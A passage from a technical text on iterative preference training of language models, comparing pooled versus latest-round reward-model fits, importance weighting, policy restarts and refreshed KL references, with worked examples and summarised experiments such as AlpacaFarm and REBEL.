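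To estimate T′, the developer can replace the unknown choice probability with the label, because the label's noise averages out. Computing the average φ̄(x) requires several responses to each prompt, including ones that no annotator saw, so unlabelled drafts are worth saving. The features must also stay the same across rounds. If the developer retrains the network that produces them, the weights change meaning and θ̂_k can't be compared with θ̂_{k+1}.

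A trained policy rarely matches the closed form exactly. Its log-probabilities for each response, the sampling temperature and any rule for choosing among drafts describe how it actually sampled, but not how those probabilities would change if θ̂ were slightly different. Gao and colleagues estimate these changes by deploying slightly altered parameters and collecting extra data from each. This takes one extra batch per parameter in every round, so a reward model with 4,096 features needs 4,096 extra batches per round. For a large model, the method is practical only if the developer can first reduce the number of parameters.

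The log should also identify annotators, because one person's labels may share errors that make 1,000 comparisons less informative than 1,000 independent ones. It should include skipped and discarded pairs, the rule for discarding them, and the rule for ending a round. The developer should record in advance which rounds will get reported intervals, since the theorem covers one predetermined round at a time. For six rounds and a given direction of interest, using 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96 for each interval gives at least 95% joint coverage of the six values in large samples.

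## Whether to keep old comparisons and where to restart each round

At the start of each round, a developer must choose which comparisons to fit, which weights to start the policy from, and which reference policy to use in the KL penalty. Researchers give conflicting advice on all three because they disagree about whether the reward model is correct.

### Pooling old and new comparisons

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and θ* doesn't change, there is no statistical reason to throw a comparison away. The information from two batches adds up, so a pooled fit is at least as accurate in every direction as a fit to either batch alone. In the wine-stain example, adding 1,000 comparisons from the starting policy to 1,000 from the aggressively updated one lowers the standard error from 0.29 to 0.13 for correctness and from 0.10 to 0.09 for detail. The old batch helps most with correctness because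 it contains many examples of the hot-water answer.

When the reward model is misspecified, the old comparisons also pull the fit towards responses that the policy no longer produces. In the A-B-C example, where the reward model can only score length, refitting on the second round alone moves the estimate from 0.43 to −0.92, but pooling the first two rounds equally moves it only to 0.40. Two thirds of the first round's pairs contain two different responses, compared with fewer than 3% of the second round's, so the informative comparisons from the first round outnumber those from the second by 24 to 1.

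The table continues both procedures at β = 0.1, with a very large batch of the same size in every round.

| After round | Estimate from latest round only | Estimate from all rounds pooled | J of the pooled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 2 | −0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 0.15 | 1.09 |
| 8 | −1.0 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

Pooling prevents the wild swings, but for several rounds the policy nearly always gives C, even though annotators prefer B to C 73% of the time. After four rounds J is still below the untrained policy's 1.00. But each new round is a smaller share of the data, so pooling works like taking smaller and smaller steps. By the eighth round the estimate is close to the stable point of 0.078, which refitting on the latest round alone never reaches.

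*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) supports this more generally by proving that methods that combine datasets from earlier retraining rounds can converge faster than the known limit for methods that use only the latest dataset. The theorem covers convergence to a stable point, which may still be a poor solution.

A compromise can beat both extremes in the early rounds. If the developer counts each second-round comparison ten times, the estimate after two rounds is 0.18 and J is 1.05. But the factor of ten suits this example, and the developer could not have worked it out from the comparisons alone.

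### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues tested these choices in AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback. In their four-round experiment, described earlier, they used a large reward model's score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained the policy for 6,000 steps per round with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Choice | Options tested | Result by the fourth round |
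|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Latest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling was slightly better than the latest round |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting weights of the policy | Original model; previous policy; a blend of the two | The original model was the most reliable |

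Pooling had the clearest advantage when the policy's KL divergence from the original model was between 50 and 200. The first-round policies' scores fell below zero beyond about 200. The version that used only the latest comparisons and the latest reward model had four random seeds, while the others had eight.

By the fourth round, pooling also gave the reward model four times as much data. The fixed-size sample separates the two effects because it mixes old and new comparisons without increasing their number. It did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the extra data. Preventing repeated instructions in the sample made little difference.

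Combining reward models with 70 million parameters worked less well than pooling. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of the models' scores worked nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every old reward model during training, whereas pooling adds compute only to the reward fit.

This experiment favours pooling in a way that real feedback might not. The simulated annotator's preferences never change, so a first-round label is as reliable in the fourth round as when it was collected. Human annotators come and go, receive new instructions and get used to the model's style. They also disagree with one another, which a single gold reward can't reproduce. The gold model may also inaccurately score the strange responses that a heavily optimized policy produces, and those responses matter most for measuring over-optimization.

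### Reweighting old comparisons

Importance weighting keeps the old labels but makes them count as if the current policy had produced the responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the reward model. If the original policy π₁ produced a pair and the current policy is πₖ, the pair's term in the log-likelihood gets the weight

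w = πₖ(a|x)·πₖ(a′|x) / [π₁(a|x)·π₁(a′|x)].

The annotator's choice probability cancels because it is the same under both policies. The developer needs no new labels, but does need the probability the original policy gave each response, so the method can't be used if that policy's checkpoint is lost.

With unlimited data, the weighted fit converges to the pseudo-true parameter for the current policy. This is an improvement if the developer wants the best fit to what the policy now produces, but it also reproduces the instability of refitting on the latest round. In the A-B-C example, reweighting the first round's comparisons gives −0.92 with no new labels.

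If the reward model is correct, the weights only add noise. Suppose the developer reweights the 1,000 wine-stain comparisons from the starting policy to match the aggressively updated one. Each comparison of A with B then counts 7.5 times, and each comparison of A with C counts 0.14 times. The standard error of the detail weight rises from 0.20 to 0.26, as if the developer had thrown away almost 40% of the data. The error in the correctness weight hardly changes. Ackermann and colleagues prove a general bound on the excess loss that is proportional to the largest weight, W, so keeping the same guarantee can take W² times as many comparisons.

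W can be very large for a language model, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each token 5% more likely than π₁ does, a pair of 106-token responses has a weight of about 31,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power η. They also replace π₁'s probability of the pair in the denominator with a mixture of 90% π₁ and 10% πₖ.

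Their method alternates between refitting the reward model and training the policy on it, and each new stage uses the previous policy as its reference. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses. The gold reward model that supplied the labels also judged these comparisons.

| Task and model | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
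| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are real, but importance weighting probably explains little of them. These runs used η = 0.001, and with the mixture, no comparison can count more than 0.23% above its normal weight. A pair that the current policy is e⁵⁰ times less likely to produce still gets about 95% of its normal weight. The refitted reward model must therefore be close to an ordinary refit on the same data. Larger values of η, up to 0.03, did no better.

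An ablation with a single seed suggests that the gain comes from changing the reference policy instead. Standard training reached 59.6%. Replacing the reference policy while keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward estimate. The rest may arise because each retrained reward model makes slightly different random errors, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones.

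The clearest evidence for the weighting itself comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional responses and a reward model with only four hidden units, where the researchers used the exact weights. Refitting made the reward model more accurate near the current policy. After three stages the policy was close to the optimum, while standard training stalled.

### Restarting the policy

In theory, the starting weights don't matter if training reaches the optimum, because the closed form for the optimal policy contains only the reward, β and the reference policy. Real training stops earlier or gets stuck. Once a policy has collapsed onto a few responses, reinforcement learning has very few different responses to compare.

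Wolf and colleagues saw this when each round continued from the previous policy. The policies over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that restarted from the original model on the same kind of data improved every round. Blending the weights of the previous policy with those it had started from gave steady progress, especially with the larger reward model, but the worst seeds still didn't recover. Restarting also has drawbacks, since the policy has to relearn everything in every round and can only get as far from the original model as one round of training allows.

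The experiment can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference policy, because each round's starting policy was also the reference for its KL penalty. The starting weights probably mattered more, because the penalty was so weak. With β = 0.0001, a KL divergence of 200 subtracts only 0.02 from the reward.

### What a refreshed reference does to the target

With a stronger penalty, the choice of reference changes what the loop converges to. Suppose each round uses the previous policy as the reference and applies the same reward r with the same β. The closed form gives

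π₁ ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref·exp(2r/β),

and after K rounds

π_K ∝ π_ref·exp(K·r/β).

K rounds therefore have the same effect as a single round with the penalty reduced from β to β/K. In the wine-stain example with β = 1, B's share grows from 28% after the first round to 87% after the sixth, and C almost vanishes. The average reward rises throughout, but J, measured with the original β and reference, falls from 1.49 to 0.66, below the untrained policy's 1.15.

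This also happens in DPO, because the labels reflect the same reward differences every round and DPO adds them to whatever reference it is given. The same cause explains the earlier IPO result from Chen, He and colleagues that partial refreshing weakens the penalty in the long run.

If the estimates differ between rounds, refreshing the reference puts their sum in the exponent, (r̂₁ + … + r̂_K)/β, so an error in the first estimate stays in every later policy. Suppose β = 1, the first round overrates answer C by 1, and all later estimates are perfect. With a fixed reference, the second round removes the mistake completely, but with a refreshed one, C's odds permanently remain 2.7 times too high. By this formula, an error grows only if the reward model repeats it every round, although *TPMM-DPO* warns that such errors may grow from round to round.

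Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar pattern in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later cycle of DPO, the preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. When every cycle continued from the previous model, which also served as the reference, these two traits often grew stronger until they reached an extreme. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and growth stopped after the second cycle. No annotators were involved, since the design fixed which response was preferred. The experiment therefore shows what happens if feedback always favours the model's latest habits, but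 not how often people's feedback does so.

One argument for refreshing the reference comes from *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models that read both images and text. It points out that DPO can stall when the preferred response is extremely unlikely under a fixed reference. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has already multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e⁵⁰. DPO's implied reward difference is then 5, and the push from another label favoring that response has fallen to 0.7% of its maximum, even though the response may still be too rare to appear. Using the current policy as the reference returns the push to 50%.

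Whether that is a benefit depends on the true reward. If the true difference is 5, DPO has stopped where it should under the penalty, and refreshing the reference overrides the penalty. A developer who wants the response to become common could lower β directly. Refreshing makes more sense when each stage teaches something new, as in that paper's curriculum, because the summed exponents then come from different lessons.

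### Two ways to stop the compounding

Kim and colleagues give two corrections. The simpler one is to keep the original π_ref in the penalty for every round, whatever policy produces the responses. The other lets the reference move but subtracts the reward that the policy has already absorbed:

r̂ₖ = r − β_c·log(πₖ/π_ref)

Here β_c sets the strength of the correction. If β_c = β, substituting r̂ₖ into the closed form cancels πₖ and leaves the target, π_ref·exp(r/β). If β_c is smaller than β, the exponent moves a fraction β_c/β of the way towards r/β_c each round. The loop then converges to the policy for a penalty of β_c, so β_c rather than β determines how far the policy finally moves.

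They tested the second correction on REBEL, using the chat task described earlier. REBEL trains the policy to match a reward model's score differences and uses the previous policy as its reference. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | REBEL | REBEL with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 43.9% |
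| 5 | 42.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL peaks in the third round, while the corrected version is still improving in the fifth. The final gap is only 1.2 points, and compounding may not fully explain the results. REBEL's first round used β = 0.000001, at which a score difference of 0.0001 should multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰. An exact update would have collapsed the policy immediately, so training must have stopped far short of the closed-form solution.

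### An experiment with human labels

An experiment with human annotators could settle these choices by varying each one independently. Its eight main arms would cover every combination of pooled or latest-round comparisons, original or previous starting weights, and a fixed or refreshed reference. Every arm should fit a separate reward model, because Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that using one explains much of the apparent advantage of repeated DPO.

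Two controls are also necessary. The first would fit a mixture of old and new comparisons no larger than the latest batch, to separate the value of old data from the value of more data. The second would keep the reference fixed but use a penalty of β/K in round K. If it performs as well as refreshing the reference, then refreshing helps only by weakening the penalty.

The arms could share the first two batches because they would be identical until the second refit. After one round, there are no old comparisons to pool, and starting from the previous policy means starting from the original model. With 10,000 comparisons per batch and four rounds, the ten arms would need 220,000 labels. The researchers could get much of the answer after the first 20,000 by fitting the latest batch, the pooled batches and the reweighted first batch, then checking which fit best predicts new human choices between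 the current policy's responses.

In every round, annotators should judge about 1,000 of the first round's pairs again, without knowing which they are. If their choices have shifted, the old labels no longer reflect their preferences, which no experiment with a fixed gold reward can detect. If their choices are stable and the pooled fit predicts best, the developer should keep all the labels. If their choices are stable but a fit to the latest batch alone predicts best, despite using half the data, the reward model is probably too limited to fit both sets of responses, and the developer should try a larger one before discarding any labels.
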